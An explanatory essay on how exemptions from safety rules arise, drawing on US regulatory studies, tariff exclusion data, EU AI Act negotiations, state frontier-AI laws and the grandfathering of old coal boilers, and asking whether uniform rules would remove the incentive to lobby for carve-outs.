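# Exemptions and carve-outs in safety regulation: how they arise and whether uniform rules remove them

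## What an exemption from a safety rule is, and why rules have them

An exemption, or carve-out, is any provision or decision that frees some person, product or use from a duty that a rule places on others like it. Safety rules in almost every field have them. In 1973, for instance, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted ships entering the Great Lakes and other inland waters from water-pollution requirements. An EPA official later explained that the agency had thought this "not an important area to deal with". For decades afterwards, ships arriving through the Saint Lawrence Seaway emptied ballast water into the lakes, and zebra mussels came with it. The mussels clog municipal drainage pipes and cause millions of dollars of damage a year. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of exemptions across US federal law, uses the episode to show that the people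 who write an exemption may know little about the harm it will cause.

Governments now writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) also have to decide whom to exempt. Some people would exempt nobody, on the theory that companies have no special treatment to seek if they all have the same duties. Whether that is right depends partly on the kind of exemption, since the people who grant exemptions, and the checks on those people, differ from kind to kind.

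### The kinds of exemption

A scope exclusion is part of the definition of what a rule covers, so nobody has to apply for it. Whoever drafts the rule decides what to exclude, and the exclusion can be hard to see. For example, an EPA regulation forbids hospitals to flush unused medicines down the drain, but it covers only drugs that count as hazardous waste. Most drugs do not, and hospital staff still flush most of those. An agency must publish its proposed text and respond to comments, but it does not have to list the people or products that the text leaves out. When Congress writes the rule, it does not have to give reasons.

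A threshold is a level of size, revenue or, in AI laws, training compute below which a duty does not apply. The US Affordable Care Act requires businesses with fifty or more full-time employees to provide health insurance, so a business with forty-nine is exempt. The drafters choose the number when they write the rule. A legislature doesn't have to explain its choice, but an agency has to defend its own if commenters challenge it.

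Grandfathering exempts things that existed before a rule from duties the rule places on newer ones. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, certain pollution limits applied only to new or significantly modified plants. Here too, legislators decide on the exemption when they adopt the rule. The businesses that benefit already exist and can ask for it, and the legislature doesn't have to give anyone a reason for granting it.

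With a delayed start, the duty exists but does not apply until a later date. Lawmakers usually set that date in the original rule. An agency may push it back, as the EPA did in 2018 with deadlines in its coal ash disposal rule, but it must issue a new regulation and publish an explanation.

An official with discretion grants a waiver to a particular applicant after the rule is in force. The standard for granting one varies widely. The Federal Aviation Administration waives its drone rules for operators who show that another method is just as safe, while the Federal Communications Commission may waive any of its regulations for "good cause". Many waiver provisions do not require the official to explain the decision publicly. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a nonbinding recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure,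 urges them to publish written reasons and treat similar applicants alike. An agency can reach the same result as a waiver by choosing not to enforce the rule. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that courts may not review such a choice.

A national-security exclusion exempts military, defence or national-security uses from a rule. It can be written into the rule or granted by a separate decision. The EPA's 2008 emission standards for small petrol engines include exemptions for national security, testing and display, and the European Union's AI Act excludes military uses entirely. In 2019, by contrast, the US State Department had to declare an emergency before a missile sale to Saudi Arabia could skip the waiting period in which Congress might have blocked it. Coglianese and colleagues object that nobody ever showed that an emergency existed.

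### How common exemptions are

Critics of regulation had been counting words in rules for some years before *Unrules*. Researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center built a database that tracks five terms that impose obligations: shall, must, may not, prohibited and required. Coglianese and colleagues reused that list and added a second list of five terms that lift obligations: waive, exclude, except, exempt and variance. They used software to count every form of each word in three bodies of federal text: the Federal Register, the daily journal in which agencies publish their proposals and decisions; the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects binding regulations; and the US Code, which collects the statutes of Congress.

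| Body of text | Words that lift duties | Words that impose duties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register, 2016 | 146,894 | 746,742 | 1 to 5.1 |
| Code of Federal Regulations, 2017 | 241,225 | 1,429,897 | 1 to 5.9 |
| US Code, 2019 | 80,566 | 524,647 | 1 to 6.5 |

Among the 1,210 costliest regulations of 1982 to 2016, the ratio was 1 to 6.0, and 84% contained at least one lifting word. Most of these regulations were expected to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. Two coders with legal training read a random sample of 150 of the counted words in context and found that 95% had the expected meaning. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the ratio barely changed between 2005 and 2017. On this evidence, exemptions are a routine part of how American officials write rules.

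The ratio does not mean that exemptions lift a sixth of all duties, because one word can lift many duties or few. One clause in the EPA's engine rules allows the agency's head to waive "the provisions of this subpart" for a manufacturer, which can cancel a great many duties at once. "Except" makes up half of the lifting words in the 2017 Code, and some of those exceptions are presumably minor. Coglianese and colleagues argue that their count understates the real extent of relief, since agencies rarely publish the waivers they grant and some exemptions, like the one for hospital medicines, use none of the five words. That seems right for the number of exemptions. They also conclude that federal regulation is far less onerous than its critics suppose, but the count gives little support for this without data on how many firms use the exemptions and what they save. The count also covers all federal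 regulation, not just safety rules, and tax rules have the highest proportion of lifting words, at about one to every three imposing ones.

Coglianese and colleagues find that US administrative law makes it easier for an agency to lift a duty than to impose one. An agency that adds a duty commenters could not have foreseen must run a new round of comment, but it almost never has to when it drops a duty at the last moment, because courts treat a retreat from a proposal as foreseeable. The White House office that reviews major regulations focuses mostly on the costs they impose, so an exemption that saves companies $100 million gets less scrutiny than a duty that costs them as much. Agencies also have less reason to publish waivers than regulations, because they generally cannot enforce an unpublished regulation, while a waiver takes effect even if nobody hears of it. Coglianese and colleagues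 drew random samples of 75 waiver provisions from the US Code and 75 from the Code of Federal Regulations. Disclosure was required or recommended for only 15% of the first sample and 20% of the second, and agencies had posted lists of recipients for at most a fifth of the provisions in either.

Safety duties are also usually easier to challenge in court than exemptions from them. A company can nearly always sue over a duty that falls on it, but people left unprotected by an exemption must first prove a concrete injury of their own, which is difficult when the harm is small and spread across many people. In the Benzene Case of 1980, the Supreme Court held that regulators had to show a "significant risk" before they tightened the workplace limit on benzene, a carcinogen. It did not object that the tighter limit excluded some 800,000 service-station workers, though none of the litigants had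 raised the point. Courts do sometimes reject exemptions. In 2014, the Supreme Court rejected one for small sources of greenhouse gases because it found that the exemption conflicted with the text of the Clean Air Act.

These procedures apply to federal agencies. A legislature can write an exemption into a statute without following them, as California and New York did with the size thresholds in their AI laws.

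### The case for exemptions and the case against

A rule is a generalisation, so it will cover some situations its drafters did not have in mind. ACUS gives this as the main reason for allowing waivers, along with emergencies that make compliance impossible or impracticable. During the Covid-19 outbreak in 2020, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued emergency authorisations for tests, treatments and vaccines. Another reason for exemptions is to cut costs and save scarce staff time. In 2015 the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures private pensions, exempted about 94% of plans and sponsors from many of its reporting requirements, partly to cut paperwork and partly to concentrate its own resources on the plans that posed the greatest risk. An exemption can also resolve a conflict between two rules. Epstein (2011), in *Government by Waiver*, says the rule of law requires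 that nobody should have to break one legal requirement to satisfy another.

But exemptions have also gone wrong. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, federal officials routinely granted exemptions from testing rules for blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency, and they approved more within days of the accident. Coglianese and colleagues say only that the exemptions "appear to have contributed" to the accident. They also report figures on medical devices. Most new devices in the United States reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which spares a device full review if it is substantially equivalent to one already approved. Devices from that route accounted for 70% of recalls of high-risk devices between 2005 and 2009. We cannot tell from this whether they failed more often than other devices without knowing what share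 of high-risk devices took the route.

The other worry is influence. In 2018 the EPA used a provision for small refineries to grant a hardship waiver to a large refinery owned by the billionaire Carl Icahn, a former adviser to President Trump. Coglianese and colleagues see undue influence in the case, though their evidence is circumstantial. ACUS observes that waiving a requirement for only some firms can look biased even when it isn't. Epstein argues that selective waivers also make companies dependent on officials' goodwill, which gives officials leverage over them. He says the FCC, for example, used its discretion over licence renewals to influence what broadcasters aired.

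None of these critics wants to abolish exemptions. Epstein accepts that a large and complex society will always produce hard cases that call for them. In *Unrules Can Unravel Business Regulations*, a short summary of their research, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters write that rules "realistically cannot exist without unrules" and ask for more transparency and oversight. The dispute is over how much discretion officials should have and who should be able to check it. A proposal to apply rules identically to everyone therefore goes further than anything in this literature.

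### What "uniform" means

People who ask for uniform AI rules may want the same duties for all developers, the same law in all jurisdictions, or the same practical burden on everyone. A law can achieve one of these without the others. When Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed her state's frontier AI law in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she agreed with the legislature on amendments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), these brought the law into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* adds that New York adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers and cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments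 made the law more uniform across the two states but not among developers, since both states still impose additional duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Bills for federal preemption, under which a national law would override state ones, also seek one law in all jurisdictions and leave open whom that law would bind.

The same duty can burden some companies more than others. Suppose compliance costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $10 million. The smaller company can reasonably object to this, which is an argument for an exemption.

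Some argue that uniform rules remove the incentive to seek exemptions, because if every developer has the same duties, none has anything to gain by asking for relief. This argument could assume either of two arrangements. Under uniform coverage, the rule applies to every developer on the same terms, but the legislature can later exempt some of them. Many obligations under the Dodd–Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, at first applied to all banks, and in 2018 Congress exempted smaller community banks from some of the capital requirements. Under equal extension of relief, any relaxation granted to one developer automatically goes to all. A company might still lobby for a weaker rule to lower its own costs, but it could not gain an advantage over its rivals that way.

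Epstein describes a centuries-old version of equal extension. The law of common carriers developed around businesses that had to accept all customers, such as the only inn or stagecoach in a town. It produced a non-discrimination rule under which a provider may waive a condition for everyone or for nobody. He thinks governments, which are monopolists when they regulate, should follow the same rule. He allows an exception when treating one person differently restores equality, such as extending the deadline for a job applicant who received the instructions a day late. ACUS also allows exceptions, asking for equal treatment of "similarly situated parties" unless there are extenuating circumstances. Equal extension therefore needs some test of which cases are alike, and a company seeking special treatment will argue that its case is different.

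### The AI regimes

Most of the AI cases come from five regimes. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI systems and general-purpose models on the European market, and its duties take effect in stages. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will require frontier developers to file disclosures, publish risk documents and report safety incidents. IRMI, a risk-management publisher, identifies these developers as those whose models are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the law firm Davis Polk says the heaviest duties fall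 on the large ones. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in Senate Bill 315. Under the voluntary US federal testing framework, developers agree to let government evaluators examine their frontier models, and a developer that declines breaks no rule.

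## How companies lobby for exemptions

A company covered by one of these laws can comply, campaign against the whole law, or lobby for an exemption. Lobbying for an exemption makes financial sense if it costs less than the exemption's value multiplied by how much the lobbying raises the chance of getting it.

Suppose a testing duty costs a developer $10 million a year, and a $1 million lobbying campaign would raise its chance of an exemption from 5% to 25%. The campaign is worth 20% of $10 million, or $2 million, in the first year alone. Suppose also that the untested models would cause $30 million of expected harm a year, spread over 100 million people. The exemption would cost the public three times what it saves the company, but each person would lose only 30 cents. Together, those people would benefit from spending up to $6 million to stop the campaign. But hardly anyone will read a draft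 law to save 30 cents, and each person would rather someone else did the work.

The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group with a lot at stake will organise, while a large group whose members each have little at stake usually won't. In 1971 George Stigler concluded that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and are its main beneficiaries. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies both arguments to AI. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, partly because agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies and turn to the industry for guidance. He proposes writing few laws specific to AI and relying on general ones, such as the law of fraud and of civil liability for harm, which apply to everyone, politically favoured or not. Companies would then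 have fewer rules to seek exemptions from, but this approach would also give up duties to test models or report incidents before anyone has been hurt.

A narrow exemption is often easier to win than repeal of the whole rule. Suppose ten companies must each spend $10 million a year to comply with a rule. Repeal would save them $100 million a year in total but cost the public $300 million, and a loss that large is more likely to attract journalists and safety groups. If a $4 million campaign raised the chance of repeal by five percentage points, it would be worth $5 million to the ten companies together but only $500,000 to any one of them. They would have to split the cost, and each would prefer the others to pay. A company seeking an exemption only for itself doesn't need the others to contribute. An exemption also leaves the law in place, so the politicians who sponsored it can still say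 they passed it.

Organised opponents can make even a narrow exemption hard to get. American companies have long asked Congress to suspend tariffs on particular products, and members introduced more than 1,400 bills to do this between 1999 and 2006. A single objection in Congress can block such a bill. A study of these bills found that a suspension was less likely to pass when other firms spoke against it. Those firms were usually few and had money at stake, which gave them a reason to object that the general public lacks.

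### Channels of influence in AI policy

Much lobbying happens in private, so researchers often have to rely on people who have watched it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February of that year. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy specialists in the European Union and Britain. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and which ways mattered most in AI.

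| Channel | Interviews naming it (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shaping which problems and remedies lawmakers consider, for instance by warning of an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and the work of trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories and posts, which can steer research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding unfavourable facts about models and publicising favourable ones |
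| Status | 7 | Using the prestige of executives and engineers to win deference |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists, who in turn influence lawmakers |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours |

Agenda-setting can produce an exemption that nobody asked for. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that developers treat military, police and surveillance uses of their models as somebody else's responsibility. Lawmakers who accept this view will write rules for those uses that leave the developers out. Companies also advocate for their interests more directly. In 2023, industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI, and 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI were with industry. Olson's argument predicts this kind of imbalance, although the number of meetings doesn't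 show what the companies got from them.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. People who use the term about AI usually mean the version associated with Stigler, in which established firms seek strict rules to keep out newcomers. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules or no rules. A former congressional staffer mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and a European policy executive mentioned moving duties from model developers to the businesses that deploy the models. Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought this was irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

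Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* they describe the companies' control over regulation as a threat to the rule of law. The table ranks channels by how many experts thought each one important, which may differ from how often it works, and the list the experts were shown may have prompted some of their answers. Donations rank low, but they matter a good deal in the one large exemption programme that has good data.

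### Evidence from tariff exemptions

In July 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and by September 2019 they covered almost all of about $550 billion in annual imports. Companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exclude a product, and the office alone decided. It said it would favour requests where the tariff would do serious harm to American interests, where nobody outside China made a substitute, or where the product was not strategically important to China.

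*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects the 52,747 requests and analyses the 7,015 from listed companies with complete data. The office approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%. The researchers looked up each company's lobbying and the donations of its political action committee, a fund that passes on contributions from employees and other affiliates. They used figures from the 2016 election cycle, when companies had little reason to expect the tariffs, so that donations made in response to them would not distort the comparison.

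When a company's donations to Republicans, who held the presidency, were one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its chance of approval was 3.94 percentage points higher. The same increase in donations to Democrats went with a 3.40-point lower chance, and the same increase in lobbying with a 2.15-point higher chance. Combining these effects, Fotak and colleagues estimate that the office would have approved about 928 requests without political spending. The difference of 94 is the net result of some companies gaining approvals and others losing them, so the number of decisions that changed was probably larger.

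The donations were small compared with the value of an approval. An approval raised the company's share price by about 0.5% over five days, or some $51 million for the median company. For a company with $7.3 billion in assets, which is about typical of the sample, one standard deviation in Republican donations is roughly $44,000. If the donations caused the whole 3.94-point difference, they added about $2 million to the expected value of a single request, and the average company filed 19. This makes it puzzling that companies didn't give far more. Fotak and colleagues suggest that the risk of backing the losing party deters them. The donations may also have caused only part of the difference.

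The effects of donations largely remained after Fotak and colleagues accounted for other possible causes, including a company's industry, home state and number of employees. The office's stated criteria also mattered. They estimate that products with a substitute available outside China were 3.3 percentage points less likely to get an exclusion, and that strategically important products, those on a list of Chinese industrial priorities, were 67 points less likely. The second estimate is hard to trust, because such products make up 62% of the approved requests in their summary figures and only 35% of the rejected ones.

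The programme also extended relief equally, in a sense, since an approval exempted every importer of the same product. Companies still sought exclusions because they avoided the tariff themselves, while rivals that imported something different gained nothing.

Fotak and colleagues ran the same analysis on a separate programme for steel and aluminium tariffs, in which the Commerce Department published each request, invited public objections and worked under an inspector general. In 14,671 requests from listed companies, neither donations nor lobbying was related to the outcome. The researchers credit the closer oversight. It may well have helped, but the department also approved almost 89% of these requests, which left much less room for political connections to affect the outcome. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers add that their findings on the Chinese tariffs come from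 a single administration. Those findings show that influence can affect who gets an exemption when officials decide case by case with little oversight. Legislatures create exemptions through a different process, by debating them and writing them into law, and for AI the best-documented examples are European.

### Two disputes over the EU AI Act

In 2023 the EU's institutions were negotiating whether the AI Act should place binding duties on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Two experts independently told Wei and colleagues that Cédric O, a former senior French official who helped to found the French developer Mistral, had lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company from the Act's requirements. Another interviewee said that industry had tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model would count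 as advanced. Two interviewees said that lobbyists in Europe also appealed to national interests by asking for rules that would favour local companies.

France, Germany and Italy took up part of this case in November 2023, when they proposed in a joint paper that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Article 53 of the final Act instead requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It exempts providers of open-source models from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risks. Providers of models that do pose such risks have further duties, and the Act presumes that a model poses them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

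The developers failed to escape binding rules, but some of them obtained a narrower exemption for open-source models. It is hard to say how much Mistral contributed to this, because other open-source developers wanted the same exemption, and two interviewees' recollections of one lobbyist aren't enough to establish what changed the negotiators' minds.

The second dispute concerned AI inside products such as machines, lifts, toys and medical devices. Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws in two sections, A and B. An AI safety component in a product covered by Section A can count as high-risk, and its maker must then meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product law. Most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products covered by Section B. In March 2026, during negotiations on a package to simplify the Act, the European Parliament proposed moving every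 law in Section A to Section B.

The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) is a note of 17 April from the Council's secretariat to national governments' representatives. It reports no support in the Council for the Parliament's proposal, which would largely exempt all these sectors from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future". The governments objected that different sectors would end up under inconsistent systems of supervision. Manufacturers had an argument for the exemption, since many of them could face two sets of requirements and two assessments for one product.

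The Council's presidency, held by the member state that chairs its meetings, drafted a compromise to remove such duplication. One part would let the Commission limit the Act's application where a product law already had similar requirements for AI. Another would narrow the definition of a safety component, so that fewer AI systems counted as high-risk. The narrower definition is a scope exclusion, which few people outside the industry would recognise as an exemption. In case the Parliament wanted more, the presidency also asked governments whether they could accept moving some laws to Section B, and gave the Machinery Regulation as an example.

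Governments that had refused to exempt every sector were therefore considering an exemption for machinery alone. This fits the argument that narrow exemptions are easier to get. It is weaker evidence of lobbying by companies, because the note names no manufacturer and attributes the original request to the Parliament.

The negotiators had to agree quickly because the package also postponed duties due to start on 2 August 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* that the French government was looking for allies in January to separate the postponement from the other amendments. Separating them would have allowed more far-reaching changes to the Act, but France met scepticism about whether this was the best way forward. In April, the Council and the Parliament were still negotiating the postponement and the other amendments together.

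### Information or favours

Companies that lobby for exemptions often know things that officials need. An importer may know that no factory outside China makes a certain part, and a machine maker may know that an existing safety test already covers the software in its product. An exemption based on such facts could be a good decision. Wei and colleagues accept this and say that some industry participation is both unavoidable and desirable. But useful facts and special pleading usually come from the same people. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. These witnesses gave Congress helpful expertise but also made points that suited their employer.

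If companies mainly inform regulators, we might expect their written submissions to contain a lot of evidence. To check this, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments sent to US federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments and form letters, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. Comments from civil-society groups and universities cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did.

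Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. The finding also counts somewhat against the idea that companies are the main suppliers of evidence. But citations are only one kind of evidence. A company may report its own costs or test results without citing anything, and former EPA regulators said in a survey that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. The researchers also could not measure whether any comment changed a decision, since many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule.

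Two of the removed form letters were nearly identical. They came from an artist in the animation industry and the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment, who both objected to "special carve outs in copyright law" for AI companies. People with small individual stakes do take part when a campaign gives them a text to sign, but earlier research found that such mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules.

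The tariff study separates information from favours more directly. Lobbying might have helped companies by giving officials useful information about a product. A donation to Democrats two years earlier has no obvious bearing on whether a product deserves an exclusion, so Fotak and colleagues read the lower approval rate for Democratic donors as political favouritism. That seems the best explanation, though some unmeasured difference between the two groups of donors could account for part of the gap. The lobbying result remains ambiguous. Lobbying had no effect in the steel and aluminium programme, where officials also had to judge whether substitutes existed. This is some evidence against the information explanation, but anyone could comment publicly on those requests, so officials may have had the facts without the lobbyists.

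Researchers could make similar comparisons for AI if governments published every exemption request with its supporting evidence and the reasons for the decision. They could compare companies with similar products and evidence but different political spending. If lobbying works by informing officials, these companies should get the same answer once officials have the facts, and a company with weak evidence should fail however much it spends. Later incident reports and compliance costs would show whether the exempted companies had told the truth about their risks and burdens. The comparison is harder for an exemption written into a statute, because legislators need not give reasons and there may be only one decision to study. Successive drafts and records of meetings with lobbyists could at least show who asked for a clause, when it appeared and whether anyone checked the claims made for it.

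## Exemptions for existing products and delayed start dates

Some companies benefit from grandfathering or a delayed start without much lobbying, because their products were there before the rule.

### Why lawmakers spare existing products

It often costs less to build pollution controls into a new factory than to fit them to an old one. The old factory's owner also invested when the law did not require controls, so changing the rules afterwards can seem unfair. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews research on American rules that are stricter for new sources of pollution than for old ones. Stavins considers both arguments for exempting old factories reasonable but incomplete. The cost argument does not account for how an exemption will affect later decisions to build. An exemption can also seem unfair to a company that must pay for controls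 when its older rival does not.

Politics favours existing factories too. An existing factory has owners, workers and a representative in the legislature, while nobody may know yet who will build the next one or where. In the 1960s, California car owners successfully fought requirements to fit emission controls to cars they already owned. Future buyers of new cars could not organise in the same way. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) points out that an exemption also gives existing owners less reason to oppose a law, which can help it pass.

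Existing companies may even want strict rules for newcomers. Stavins explains that raising the cost of new factories through regulation keeps competitors out and lets existing firms charge more. This is the kind of regulatory capture associated with Stigler. Environmental groups often support strict standards for new factories too, because these at least look like progress.

### How an exemption keeps old plants running

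Suppose a power company could save $20 million a year, after paying for construction, by replacing an old plant with a new one. Without a pollution rule, it would replace the plant. Now suppose a law requires new plants to have pollution controls that cost $25 million a year but exempts old ones. Replacing the plant would leave the company $5 million a year worse off, so it would keep the old one. If the law required the same controls on both, the company would pay $25 million either way and would build the new plant to save the $20 million.

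The exemption can leave the air dirtier than it would be with no rule. Suppose the old plant emits 100 tons of pollution a year, while a new one would emit 60 tons without controls and 10 with them. With no rule, the company builds the new plant and emits 60 tons. If a rule exempts the old plant, the company keeps running it and emits 100 tons. If the rule covers both, the company builds the new plant with controls and emits 10 tons.

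An old plant that is exempt from pollution controls will eventually wear out. If its maintenance costs rise by $1 million a year, then after five years replacing it will save $25 million a year, enough to cover the controls a new plant needs, and the owner will no longer gain from the exemption. But if legislators tighten the standard so that the controls cost $35 million a year, the owner will wait fifteen years to replace it. A stricter rule for new plants can therefore increase pollution for a time by keeping old plants running longer.

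Stavins finds the same delay in a model of a whole industry. Companies build new machines until the last one just earns back its price, and they scrap a machine when its yearly maintenance costs as much as it brings in. Suppose maintenance costs start at zero and rise by $1 million a year. A machine that lasts T years must then bring in $T million a year. Ignoring interest, it earns T²/2 million dollars after maintenance over its life, and this must equal its price. A machine that costs $450 million therefore lasts 30 years. If the law adds $150 million of controls to the price, companies will build new machines only once revenue per machine has risen enough to cover the controls. Owners of exempt machines receive the higher revenue too, so they keep their machines for almost 35 years.

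### Evidence from American coal plants

In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a permit process under the Clean Air Act for new plants and for old ones that undergo major modifications. New coal boilers at large power stations had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide, which damages people's lungs and contributes to acid rain, from their exhaust. In practice, companies had to install scrubbers to do this. According to the EPA, a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run.

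Legislators expected the exemption for old boilers to matter less over time, because power plants then lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker said that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. In *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a discussion of their book on the subject, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke blame the exemption for the Act's failure to meet its health goals.

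The old boilers might have stayed open even without the exemption, so *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compares exempt boilers with those that had to comply. Revesz, one of the four authors, had already argued that the exemption did harm. An earlier draft, *Still your grandfather’s boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), explains the data and methods. The draft's data cover 1,238 boilers at 429 power plants between 1985 and 2017, during which 542 of the boilers retired. No complete official list of exempt boilers existed, so the researchers worked out each boiler's status from its size, use and age. In unclear cases, they asked state officials or the plants when construction had begun. They also compiled each state's own limits on sulphur dioxide, which applied to many of the exempt boilers.

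The exempt boilers ran for fewer hours and were more likely to have retired, which seems to contradict the theory, but they were also older and smaller. The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for these differences and for location, fuel prices, electricity demand and other pollution rules. They could compare boilers of similar age that had different duties because Congress and the EPA had applied the scrubber requirement to large power-station boilers first and to smaller industrial boilers years later. They classified each boiler by its original status, even if it later lost the exemption. Otherwise, the boilers that owners thought worth upgrading would have dropped out of the exempt group and distorted the comparison.

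| Estimated effect of the exemption | 2022 draft | 2025 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a boiler retires in a given year | 1.5 percentage points lower | 2.4 percentage points lower |
| Hours run each year | 787 more | About 1,150 more |
| Damage from extra sulphur dioxide | $65 billion in 1998, falling to just over $10 billion in 2017 | Up to $2.5 billion a year |

The published estimate means that the exemption cut a boiler's yearly chance of retirement by 60%, from about 4% to 1.6%. At those rates, about a third of boilers would retire within ten years without the exemption, but only 15% with it. In the draft, Bialek and colleagues estimated that exempt boilers also emitted 2.05 pounds more sulphur dioxide per hour, while running, for each megawatt of capacity. Combining the longer lives, longer hours and higher emission rates, they calculated that about 500 exempt boilers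 would have emitted around 1.5 million tons less in 1998 without the exemption, a cut of about a third.

According to both versions, the exemption kept boilers open and increased their use, but the published estimate of the damage is a small fraction of the draft's. In the draft, Bialek and colleagues multiplied very large changes in emissions by the estimated harm of one extra ton, and they acknowledged that this method would tend to overstate the total. The results also depend on how well the model adjusts for age, since the raw figures show the opposite. When they compared only boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, the effects were smaller but in the same direction.

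The exemption had less effect in states with strict sulphur dioxide limits of their own. This supports the explanation, because those limits made old boilers more expensive to run and so reduced the advantage of being exempt. The effect on running hours was no longer statistically significant after about 2010, when natural gas became cheap and the government announced new environmental rules.

Earlier studies also found that stricter rules for new plants keep old ones open, but their findings on pollution differ. One study that Stavins reviews estimated that environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly did not find that older plants emitted significantly more. Stavins suggests that this may be because new coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so replacing old plants would have reduced emissions little.

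Bushnell and Wolfram's results on retirement are weaker. They compared power plants in counties that met federal air-quality standards with plants in counties that did not, where new plants faced stricter requirements. If the exemption kept old plants open, they should have lasted longer in the counties with dirty air. Instead, plants in counties with too much ozone were about three times as likely to close. That pattern changed when many other counties in the same state also had dirty air, perhaps because it was then hard to build a replacement nearby. Bushnell and Wolfram call this evidence only "suggestive". Their comparison could easily have missed most of the exemption's effect, because new coal plants needed scrubbers in every county, so the main cost the exemption avoided was much the same everywhere.

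They found clearer effects from the rule on major modifications. Congress included this rule to stop owners from rebuilding exempt plants indefinitely, but the EPA enforced it lightly for years. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke Energy replaced worn-out parts of old plants at several times the original cost of the generating units. In 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utilities and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over modifications going back 15 to 20 years. The companies replied that the work was routine maintenance. When Detroit Edison proposed more efficient turbine blades in 2000, an EPA official ruled that this too was a major modification, and the company agreed to limit the plant's output.

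Bushnell and Wolfram compared plants without scrubbers, which had a lot to lose from such a ruling, with plants that already had them. Between 1998 and 2002, when the risk of enforcement was highest, the plants without scrubbers cut capital spending more. Their operating costs and fuel efficiency did not noticeably change. A later version of the study, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found no discernible effect on emissions. In 2003 the EPA decided that owners could spend up to 20% of a plant's capital cost each year without losing the exemption, which in effect removed the risk.

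### The EU AI Act's transitional rules

The EU AI Act also has to define which changes end an exemption. Article 111 covers AI systems and models that were on the market before the duties covering them began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of these arrangements and moved machinery to Section B of Annex I.

| Duties | Original start | Current start | Products already on the market |
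|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, for example in hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
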